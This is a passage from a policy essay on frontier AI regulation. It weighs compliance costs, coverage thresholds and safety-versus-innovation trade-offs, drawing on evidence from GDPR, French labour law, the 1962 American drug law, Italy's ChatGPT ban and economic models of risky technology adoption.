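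The estimate assumes that five additional employees could do the internal testing in three to five months, and it leaves out the cost of delay. For a model that would earn €10 million a month, a three-month delay would cost €30 million, far more than the tests themselves. The final Act also differs from the draft.

Cost estimates for the EU's high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, don't apply to frontier models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats one estimate that the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, and another that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. These costs fall on companies that sell a product for a particular use, and those companies may be small. Applying the 17% to a €2 billion frontier model would give €340 million, about 240 times The Future Society's figure.

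American estimates of compliance costs are mostly in hours. In 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed that developers of the largest models report every quarter on their training plans, security and safety tests (Federal Register, 2024). According to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), the department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total for at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. Industry groups called that far too low, and one technology executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, so the estimates were never tested.

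Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also asked chatbots how many hours it would take to comply with New York's RAISE Act. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and the bill they read included audits and a ban on some releases, which are not in the final law. But at $200 an hour, even the highest estimate comes to $562,000, or about 0.1% of revenue for a company just over the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

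Official estimates can be far too low or far too high. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which checks federal spending for Congress. The office found one paperwork estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

The number of companies a law covers can matter more than the hours it requires of each. California officials expected new privacy rules to require 120 hours of risk assessment per business in the first year. If all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to comply, the total would be about 6.3 million hours, more than 1,200 times the Commerce Department's figure for frontier developers. Total compliance time is therefore a stronger objection to broad rules on everyday uses of AI than to a reporting requirement for 15 companies.

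### Where to draw the line

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the experts whom Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 describe four things a threshold can measure: the developer's characteristics, such as staff or revenue; the money or computation used in training; the model's performance on tests; and the model's impact, such as how many people use it. They advise lawmakers to start from the purpose of the rule. A law meant to protect start-ups might use revenue, while one meant to prevent the misuse of dangerous abilities might use test results.

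Lawmakers must also consider when anyone can know whether a developer meets a threshold. A developer can estimate training compute before it starts, but it learns test results only after training and user numbers only after release, when it's too late to impose a duty on how it chooses its training data. Outsiders also need a way to check whether a developer is covered. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that left companies to decide whether it applied to them. When a company published nothing, the public couldn't tell whether it was exempt or breaking the law.

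#### Training compute

Training compute is easy to estimate early, and high compute thresholds exempt most companies. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that frontier rules would reach only five to ten companies, each training a frontier model once or twice a year, so compliance would cost a small fraction of what development does. His argument depends on the best models continuing to need enormous amounts of compute.

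A fixed compute threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. The Future Society counted two private-sector models above 10^25 operations in December 2023. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a count of 30 by early 2025. The two counts may use different methods, but the increase is clear, and Belfield expected governments to keep raising their thresholds.

Developers and regulators can also disagree about what to count. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model, 3 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data for it, and 1 × 10^25 on failed runs. The total could be 0.8, 1.1 or 1.2 × 10^26, and only the first is below the American threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states could answer such questions differently, and that companies would design their training to stay just under the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute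 shouldn't be the only test and works best as an easy first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look.

#### Training spending

A threshold in dollars doesn't automatically cover more developers when chips become cheaper. Before the governor's rewrite, the New York legislature's bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total and more than $5 million on a single frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). But the same training run might cost $120 million for a company that rents its chips and $80 million for one that owns them. A spending test also favours efficient developers, which helps competition, but their models can be as dangerous as those that cost more to train.

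#### Revenue

Revenue already appears in a company's accounts, but it is a better measure of what the company can afford than of how dangerous its models are. Bommasani and colleagues generally advise against using the usual measures of company size, because a small developer can build an influential and risky model, while a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. The state laws require both high revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a supermarket chain has no obligations unless it trains such a model. But the revenue requirement can still leave out a small developer with a risky model.

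### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan base their test on how much a company spends on AI research. They expect it to need fewer updates than a training compute threshold, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the technology.

Their approach also avoids having to define a "new" model. A law on companies could require a report every few months, rather than one for each new model, on any major new ability or dangerous behaviour in the systems a developer is training, storing or offering.

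They reject starting regulation only when a developer finds a dangerous ability, because developers would then have a reason not to look for one. If a test costing $1 million had a 50% chance of triggering new duties costing $5 million a year, a company that cared only about money would skip the test.

A developer might divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none crosses the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that the trick would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. They have a weaker answer to the possibility that dangerous abilities spread to hundreds of smaller developers. They recommend making critical infrastructure harder to attack, but admit that they don't have a good plan for regulating everyone behind the frontier.

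### Four hard cases

The next table applies four tests to invented developers. For the third, it counts only the computation that the company itself used.

| Developer | Over 10^26 operations? | Over $100 million to train? | Over $500 million in revenue? | Over $1 billion a year on AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of a cheap model that matches the frontier | No | No | No | No |
| Frontier start-up with $490 million in revenue | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
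| Company that fine-tunes someone else's model | No | No | No | No |
| Non-profit that releases an open-weight frontier model | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The first developer resembles DeepSeek. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) says that DeepSeek matched frontier models at a fraction of their training cost, partly because American export controls pushed Chinese developers to be efficient. DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. The run took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold.

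The EU has the most flexible approach. The Commission can consider test results or whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users when deciding whether to designate a model below the threshold, and a panel of scientists can alert it to models that the numerical thresholds miss. But this means a small developer can't be sure in advance which duties it will have.

The start-up with $490 million in revenue has only the lighter state duties, though its risk won't suddenly change when it earns another $10 million. A more serious problem is that the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer whose revenue grows from $300 million in 2027 to $3 billion in 2028 won't count as large until January 2029, and it could release several powerful models before then. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text reduces this delay by also covering companies that plan to spend more than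 $1 billion on AI research in the current year.

Whether the rules cover a company that adapts other firms' models depends on the details of the definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law excludes companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them. But fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26 total, as Davis Polk notes. If a start-up inherited the original developer's total, a small amount of fine-tuning could make it a frontier developer. California avoids this by counting only the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use. In the EU, the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

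These rules exempt a clinic that teaches a model its own medical vocabulary, but also someone who removes an open-weight model's safeguards, because doing so takes very little computation. Lowering the compute threshold enough to cover that person would also cover thousands of harmless projects. A law could instead forbid distributing a model after deliberately removing its protections against severe misuse, however little computation the removal took.

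A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so a duty to shut down every copy would amount to a ban on open-weight release. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down models they controlled. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53 says the newer bill doesn't require this ability. The European Commission's power to order a recall would also be of limited use for open-weight models.

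Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects, but few volunteer projects could afford a training run of 10^26 operations. The larger problem is that an open-weight developer may not know who is using its model or for what, so it can't report every accident. It can still test the model before release, and testing matters more than it does for a closed model because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. A revenue threshold works badly here because the non-profit in the table has only the lighter duties, even though its mistakes would be permanent.

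### Evidence from European data protection law

Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, with only limited relief for small ones. Economists have measured its effects on phone apps, website suppliers and investment in start-ups, and their findings show what can happen when a law applies to companies of nearly every size.

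In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR caused about a third of the apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left had few users. Their model of the app market estimated that the long-run benefit to consumers fell by about a third, without counting the value of better privacy. Most of the loss in the model comes from apps that nobody launched, since it is hard to predict which new apps will become popular. The results depend heavily on comparing the store before and after the law, so other changes at Google in the same period might explain part of the fall.

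GDPR also seems to have helped the largest suppliers, at least for a while. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

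In a 2018 version of *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture investment in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. They found that the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6%. The study covers only the first months after the law took effect. Its method attributes any change in the gap between the two to GDPR, so an American investment boom in that period would have made the European decline look larger.

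Together, these studies are good evidence that a broad rule can reduce entry and help large firms, though the effect on concentration may be brief. None of them measures the law's effect on privacy, so we can't tell from them whether the law did more good than harm.

### Why an exemption changes the result

A frontier law that exempts small firms shouldn't have the same effect in the same way. An app developer with two employees had to comply with GDPR, but an AI start-up of that size can't train a frontier model, so it has no obligations under the American state laws. If it had a 5% chance of one day facing compliance costs of $5 million a year, its expected future cost would be $250,000 a year, which would matter little to an investor hoping it becomes a very large company.

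Customers could still impose part of the burden on exempt developers. Websites kept Google and Facebook as vendors, perhaps because large vendors seemed less likely to get them into legal trouble. A hospital might likewise prefer an AI developer that has a published framework and an audit. An exempt start-up would have to produce similar documents to win the contract, though it could choose a cheaper version and wouldn't risk a fine.

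The exemption can also discourage companies near the threshold from growing. If the extra duties cost $5 million and the profit margin is 20%, a company that has just reached $500 million in revenue needs another $25 million to make as much profit as it did just below the line. A company growing 5% a year would take a full year to get there, so it might delay a product or a sale to stay under the line. A company that doubles its revenue every year would take less than four weeks, so it has little reason to slow down.

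France offers evidence of this from outside AI. Many of its labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and unusually many firms have 49. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen estimated that these laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. The effect is probably weaker for frontier developers, because they grow quickly and managers can control revenue less precisely than headcount. It could become stronger if later laws make the duties more expensive or the industry's growth slows.

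Lawmakers can reduce this effect by phasing in the duties. If the $5 million cost rose evenly as revenue grew from $500 million to $1 billion, each additional $100 million in revenue would add $1 million in compliance costs and $20 million in profit before those costs, so a company would have no financial reason to stay small.

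## The trade-off between safety and innovation

Exempting small firms limits what a rule costs them, but the rule can still slow the large developers that build the best models. The trade-off between safety and innovation is the amount of useful progress the public gives up for a given reduction in expected harm. If a testing rule delays products, depriving users of $6 billion in benefits, and lowers expected harm by $20 billion, the public gives up 30 cents of benefit for each dollar of harm avoided. If the same delay lowers expected harm by only $2 billion, the public gives up $3 for each dollar. Innovation slows equally in both cases, so a critic of a rule needs to estimate the harm it prevents as well as the slowdown it causes.

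The number of models or patents is a poor measure of useful progress, because a model that mostly helps fraudsters raises that number without making people better off. Some rule changes improve both safety and innovation, such as replacing a slow, uninformative test with a quick, informative one.

### Four ways to lose progress

In an invented example, a model would bring its users $1 billion of benefits a month for 24 months, until its successor replaces it.

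| Effect of the rule | What happens | Benefits lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The model comes out three months late, and its successor on time | $3 billion |
| Cancelled project | The developer never builds the model | $24 billion, less the value of what its staff build instead |
| Redirected research | Staff spend time on required tests, and the model is a tenth less useful | $2.4 billion, less the value of what the tests teach |
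| Slower adoption | Half the customers wait six months | $3 billion |

Delay is the easiest to observe, and the harm it does depends on what people are waiting for. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) found that approving vaccines quickly in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits because it improved health and changed the course of the economy. He adds that people waiting for an approved drug often take unapproved ones. Customers waiting for a frontier model might likewise turn to a less careful developer, which would be another example of the displacement problem.

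Cancelled projects are harder to count because nobody can survey the users of a product that never existed. They are most likely when a fixed cost has to be recovered from a small market. Danzon and Keuffel (2014) explain in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* that the cost of getting a drug approved doesn't fall much when few people have the disease, so companies develop fewer drugs for rare conditions. Congress responded in 1983 with tax credits and seven years of market exclusivity for such drugs. By 1998 their number was more than five times what it had been in 1979, while the number of other drugs hadn't doubled. Some of the increase came from companies seeking approval for rare uses of drugs that also had large markets, but the law shows that a government can offset part of this loss without dropping the safety rule.

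The table shows the same loss from slower adoption as from delay, but slower adoption lets the first customers discover faults before everyone else depends on the product. Future customers learn nothing about a model while it sits in a laboratory for three months.

### French firms with almost 50 employees

The French labour laws that keep many firms at 49 employees also appear to reduce innovation. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, followed the patents of 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007. The share of firms with a patent rises steadily with size but drops just below 50 employees. The drop could have other causes, so they also looked at how firms responded when foreign demand for their exports rose. Exporters generally filed more patents, but the response was much smaller among those with 45 to 49 employees, which suggests they were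 reluctant to grow.

They then used a model of economic growth to estimate the effect on the whole economy. In the model, the laws act like a 2.6% tax on the profits of firms above the threshold and reduce innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from firms that have already crossed the threshold and gain less from growing further. This estimate is less certain than the finding about firms near the threshold, because it depends on the model being right about firms far from the threshold.

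Critics of AI rules can draw only limited support from the study for two other reasons. The laws reduced incremental patents but had little effect on radical ones, perhaps because a firm that is going to grow past the size threshold where the laws apply wants to grow well past it. Aghion and colleagues also measured only the costs of the laws and left out any benefits to workers. Studies they cite by Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian found that laws against unfair dismissal increased innovation, possibly because employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer can't threaten to fire them.

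The burden of a frontier law is similar in size to the French burden only for companies just above the threshold. The $5 million compliance cost in the earlier example was about twice the French burden for a developer with $500 million in revenue, but about a fiftieth of it for one with $50 billion. A law would need to cost the largest developers much more than $5 million, probably through delay, to reduce their research noticeably.

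### The American drug law of 1962

The best-known evidence of a large loss of innovation comes from medicines. Before 1962, an American company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected it as unsafe within 180 days. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments removed the deadline, required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the agency control over clinical trials.

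Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of drugs with a new active ingredient fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 drug law, he fitted an equation to 15 years of earlier data, relating new drugs mainly to market size. It predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. After weighing the value of the missing drugs against the money patients no longer wasted on ineffective ones, he estimated that the law cost patients as much as a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases would have.

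Economists have disputed the first step ever since. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that Peltzman had blamed regulation for everything his equation couldn't explain. Companies might have used up the easiest discoveries in the 1950s. Advances in science were making safety tests more elaborate and expensive anyway. Thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, had also made doctors and manufacturers more cautious just as the law changed.

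Britain offers a useful comparison because its companies worked with the same science and faced the same scandal under different rules. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline reflects every cause except the American law, then the law roughly halved the number of new drugs per research dollar. That is a large loss, but other causes would still account for much of the decline. The law's true effect may be somewhat larger, because British companies also sold drugs in the United States and had to meet American requirements.

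The law seems to have removed good drugs along with bad ones. Peltzman compared expert assessments of drugs from before and after the law, and by these measures fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective in either period. This evidence contradicts the FDA's initial reply that only unimportant drugs had disappeared.

People still draw opposite lessons from this history. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) presents the amendments as the foundation of modern drug safety. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, call the law a worse tragedy than thalidomide, arguing that it kept beneficial drugs from patients for six decades. They are right that it would have done little to prevent the original disaster, since the FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the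 old law, though some doctors had received it for experiments. But Peltzman's 1973 estimate leaves out the law's effect on drug safety, so it isn't enough by itself to establish that the law caused more deaths than it prevented.

The drug law is much closer to a licence for frontier models than to the state laws, which require neither approval nor proof that a product is useful. A licence might cost more for AI than for drugs, because a model can be out of date within a year, while a patent protects a drug for much longer. The benefits could also be greater, because patients and doctors eventually stop buying a drug that doesn't work, while an AI-enabled attack mostly hurts people who aren't customers.

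### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy provides the closest thing to an experiment with AI itself. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools that get around internet blocks. A later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers over 36,000 programmers and finds that less experienced users briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced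 ones became less productive at routine tasks. The estimate that output fell by half shouldn't carry much weight, because the results change so much with the sample and the measure.

Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and Ni found that Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI had share returns about 9% lower during the ban than less exposed companies. That suggests investors expected the ban to hurt the more exposed companies, but other news in the same few weeks could have affected the two groups differently.

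All three studies measure what happens when people suddenly lose a tool they already use, not whether anyone invents less. The European Commission's power to restrict or recall a model could cause a similar loss, but a duty to publish a safety framework could not.

### When regulation prompts innovation

The Porter hypothesis is the claim that a well-designed rule can push companies to innovate enough to recover some or all of the cost of complying. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued for it in 1995 with examples from environmental law. Pollution is often wasted material, so a factory that has to stop releasing a chemical may find a way to reuse it and save money.

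Economists test three versions of the claim that regulation can spur innovation. In the *weak* version, a rule leads companies to innovate in the area it covers. In the *strong* version, the savings from that innovation exceed the cost of complying. In the *narrow* version, rules that set a goal and let companies choose the method produce more innovation than rules that prescribe the method.

The weak version has the most support. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) found that the EU's carbon market raised low-carbon patenting by about 10% among the companies it covered, without reducing their other patents. Jaffe and Palmer (1997) found that American industries with rising pollution-control costs later spent more on research, but found little sign that these industries patented more. Lanoie and colleagues (2011) surveyed about 4,200 facilities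 in seven rich countries and found strong support for the weak version, some for the narrow one and none for the strong one. Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) found that stricter air-quality rules reduced the productivity of polluting American factories by about 2.6%.

Another objection to the strong version of Porter's hypothesis is that companies don't need a law to make them adopt a change that saves them money. Porter answers that managers overlook opportunities until something forces them to look. That is plausible for a busy factory manager, but less plausible for frontier developers, which already employ many researchers to find improvements.

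AI safety rules could well produce more safety research, such as better ways to test a model or detect that it is deceiving its developer. Some of that work would also make products more reliable and help sales. The narrow version of the Porter hypothesis, which holds that flexible rules encourage more innovation than prescriptive ones, favours laws like California's SB 53. A carbon market is also flexible, but it sets a firm limit on total emissions. SB 53 has no equivalent limit, so it puts less pressure on developers to innovate.

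### Trust, certainty and investment

A rule can also increase innovation by helping buyers recognise a good product. If half of new drugs are worth $100 to a patient, half are worthless, and nobody can tell them apart, a careful buyer will pay at most $50. A drug that works but costs $60 to supply then never reaches the market. A trustworthy certificate would let the drug's maker charge up to $100, giving it a reason to develop the drug. Katz (2007), in *Pharmaceutical Lemons*, argues that drug approval provides this certification and that most cost-benefit studies have overlooked this benefit. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a reply to Peltzman, makes the same argument about research: without someone to judge their quality, cheap, poor clinical trials drive out expensive, good ones.

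Peltzman had acknowledged this possibility in a footnote, writing that the number of new drugs would have risen after 1962 if certification had been valuable enough. The number fell, so in that case the benefit of certification didn't make up for its cost. Certification could still help AI developers whose customers, such as hospitals, can't judge safety for themselves. It would do less to prevent catastrophes, which mostly hurt people other than those customers.

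Evidence that clear rules attract investment comes mostly from schemes that companies choose to join. Britain's financial regulator runs a sandbox, in which firms test new products on real customers under supervision. Abiri reports that the sandbox cut the time to reach the market by 40% and that firms completing their tests attracted 6.6 times as much later investment as their peers. But the regulator selected promising firms, which would probably have attracted more money anyway. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, 2020) tried to correct for this and estimated that the sandbox increased the capital a firm raised by about 15%. Because the sandbox helps firms deal with existing regulation, these results show that guidance is valuable but not that firms would be worse off with no rules.

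Eguiluz and colleagues make a broader case from aviation. In 1959, an airline passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1-in-25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. In recent years, the chance in the United States or EU has been 1 in 29 million. Regulation explains only part of this improvement, because better engines, navigation and training also contributed. But the example does show that an industry can grow under strict safety rules.

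### Waiting to learn

Even if a rule slows innovation, the delay can be worthwhile. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman ask how fast an economy should adopt a productive but possibly dangerous technology. In their model, people become more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology can't go back to the old one. So the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and faster as confidence grows.

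Whether delaying a technology is worthwhile depends partly on how likely the delay is to reveal any danger. In a simplified example, a technology would be worth $100 billion in its first year but has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case adopting it widely would eventually cause $2 trillion in irreversible damage. Waiting a year gives up the $100 billion. If the year is certain to reveal any danger, waiting avoids $200 billion in expected damage and is clearly worthwhile. If the year has only a 40% chance of revealing it, waiting avoids $80 billion in expected damage, which is less than the $100 billion given up. Waiting breaks even when that chance is 50%.

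Their most surprising result is that faster technological growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. If faster growth doubled the eventual damage in the example to $4 trillion, waiting would still cost only the first year's $100 billion, and it would be worthwhile even with only a 25% chance of revealing the danger.

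In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. A tax on every use would help but generally wouldn't be enough, since some industries could cause far more damage than others. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest also keeping the technology out of the riskiest uses until people know more.

The conclusion depends on people learning by waiting. In the basic version of the model, they learn just as much whether many industries use the technology or hardly any do. This assumption fits research that continues during a pause, but not faults that appear only when millions of people use a product. If people learn only through use, a small trial is better than a ban or a full release. The model also treats adoption as the dangerous step, so it is little help with an accident inside a laboratory, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

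### Growth against the risk of extinction

Stanford economist Charles Jones considers a more extreme choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of running it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Society chooses how long to run AI and then stops it, which ends both the growth and the risk.

The best time to stop is when

*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g*/δ.

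Here *c* is yearly consumption, *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing it brings, *u*′(*c*) is the extra wellbeing from a little more of it, *g* is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. The left side is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones starts it at about 6, based on what Americans pay to avoid deadly risks. This value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from another dollar. With 10% growth and 1% risk, the right side is 10, so society should run AI until the value of a year of life reaches 10.

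How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The higher γ is, the less extra consumption matters to people who are already well off.

| γ | Years to run AI | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

The same growth and risk can therefore justify either accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction or stopping within a few years. If the yearly risk were 2%, the right side would be 5, which is below 6, and society should never start. Jones also considers the possibility that AI cures diseases. Even people with a high γ should then accept much more risk, because AI would give them extra years of life as well as more things to buy.

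In this model, a safety rule helps if it cuts the yearly risk by a larger proportion than it cuts growth. Doubling consumption at 10% growth and 1% yearly risk takes about seven years and carries a 6.7% chance of extinction. A rule that lowered growth to 8% and risk to 0.5% would reduce that chance to 4.2%. A rule that halved growth and left the yearly risk unchanged would raise it to 13%, because society would be exposed to the risk for twice as long.

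That last result depends on Jones's assumption that risk builds up with each year of use. If the risk comes instead from each new advance, slower progress spreads the same total risk over more years, and any extra time for safety research could reduce that total. The society in his model can also stop AI everywhere at once, which no state or national law can do.

### A break-even calculation

For losses short of extinction, a simpler calculation is enough. A rule is worth its cost if that cost per year is less than the loss multiplied by the fall in its yearly chance. For example, a rule that costs $10 billion a year and guards against a $5 trillion loss is worth its cost if it cuts the yearly chance of that loss by more than 0.2 percentage points ($10 billion ÷ $5 trillion). The next table gives the cut required for other invented figures.

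| Yearly cost of the rule | Loss of $500 billion | Loss of $5 trillion | Loss of $50 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.2 points | 0.02 points | 0.002 points |
| $10 billion | 2 points | 0.2 points | 0.02 points |
| $100 billion | 20 points | 2 points | 0.2 points |

The cost of regulation includes lost innovation as well as paperwork. A three-month delay to products worth $40 billion a year to their users costs $10 billion, even if the rules require no paperwork. By contrast, a reporting law that causes no delay but costs ten developers $5 million each costs $50 million in total. That law breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of a $5 trillion loss by just 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000.

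The existing risk limits how much any rule can achieve. If the chance of the $5 trillion loss is 1% a year, the $10 billion rule has to remove a fifth of that risk to break even. If the chance is 0.1%, the rule costs more than it saves even if it removes the risk completely.

A larger possible loss strengthens the case for a rule that makes the loss less likely, and the case against one that makes it more likely. If the $10 billion rule raises the yearly chance of the loss by 0.1 percentage points, it adds $5 billion in expected harm to its cost when the loss is $5 trillion, and $50 billion when the loss is $50 trillion. Such a rule would do net harm even if it were free.

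Legislators usually won't know whether a rule will reduce the risk or increase it. Suppose the rule either cuts the chance of the $5 trillion loss by 0.5 percentage points or raises it by 0.3 points by shifting work to careless developers. The rule is worth $10 billion a year only if the probability that it works is above 62.5%.

### What each side must assume

Supporters of a burdensome rule, such as a licence with a long wait, must assume that the danger is large enough for the rule to matter, that the rule removes a substantial part of it, and that careful developers won't lose customers to careless ones. Supporters of a reporting law that is easy to comply with can assume much less. Opponents of a licence need only believe that it would delay valuable products and prevent little harm. To reject the reporting law on the same grounds, they would have to show that it has large hidden burdens,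 prevents almost nothing or makes people less safe.

Evidence could settle several of these points. Developers' records could show how many hours staff spend on compliance and how long it delays the release of finished models. Release dates can show delays, including later launches in Europe, though companies also postpone products for reasons unrelated to regulation. Regulators could ask developers to record when in the testing period they find each serious fault. If they find nearly all of them in the first two weeks, most of a required three-month testing period is probably wasted.

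The effect on frontier research as a whole will be much harder to measure. Aghion and colleagues could compare thousands of firms on either side of a threshold, but there are too few frontier developers for that, and most of them sell in every regulated state. The chance of a catastrophe is also hard to measure. Even if the risk were 1% a year, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90%, so one quiet decade wouldn't distinguish that risk from 0.1% a year. No data can determine how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for longer or richer lives.

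## Legislating early, waiting, and repairing flawed laws

Much of the evidence about frontier AI rules will take years to arrive, so legislators must either act without it or wait. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why both choices can go wrong, a problem called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, builders had put asbestos in many homes and schools before researchers proved that it caused cancer.

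### How the dilemma applies to AI

The speed of AI development makes it harder to legislate early. If a law's first obligations take effect three years after its first draft, and developers release a new generation of models every six months, the law will apply to models six generations newer than the ones its drafters studied. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT, and its draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators had to add one during the negotiations.

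Kolt (2024) argues that AI's most damaging effects are hard to predict because technical progress is hard to predict. But waiting to legislate helps only if what lawmakers learn in the meantime still applies when they act. A test of whether a 2023 chatbot could help a novice make a weapon reveals little about a model released three years later. Knowledge about companies, such as whether they hide accidents, probably stays useful for longer. An early law on reporting accidents therefore requires less foresight than one that prescribes a test.

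AI is easier to change later when developers keep models on their own servers, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. Laws can also become hard to change, because companies hire staff to comply with them and auditors come to depend on the fees. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse applies to statutes as well as technologies.

### The argument for waiting

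Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, opposed California's SB 1047 partly because they thought it came too early, when nobody yet knew what reasonable safety standards for a general-purpose model were or how to meet them. They argue that if the first carmakers had faced a similar duty without guidance, there might have been no cars at all. They also think a mistake would have lasting effects, because companies plan AI investments years in advance and even a short delay could set the whole country back. Ball did not oppose all frontier regulation, and a year later he and Ramakrishnan proposed the company-based rules described earlier.

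Ball and Rozenshtein add that engineers built steam engines a century before anyone understood their physics. But boiler explosions on American steamboats killed thousands of people before Congress passed an effective safety law in 1852. The example shows that a technology can advance without much theory or regulation, but not that waiting to regulate it is safe.

Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, made a similar case against the New York legislature's original bill. He argues that controls before release often come too early for anyone to identify the critical risks. The bill would have required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks, and judges with little technical training would have had to decide what those words meant. Later courts might have felt bound by those judges' mistakes. Most of this objection doesn't apply to the final law, which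 dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

### The argument for a modest law now

Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, replies that many of these objections would apply to any law, since every statute has some vague terms and every regulator has a limited budget. He thinks most proposed AI bills are much worse than SB 1047 or the RAISE Act, so rejecting a modest bill is likely to lead to a worse law or none. In his view, critics should hold out for something better only if they can describe it and have reason to expect Congress to pass it.

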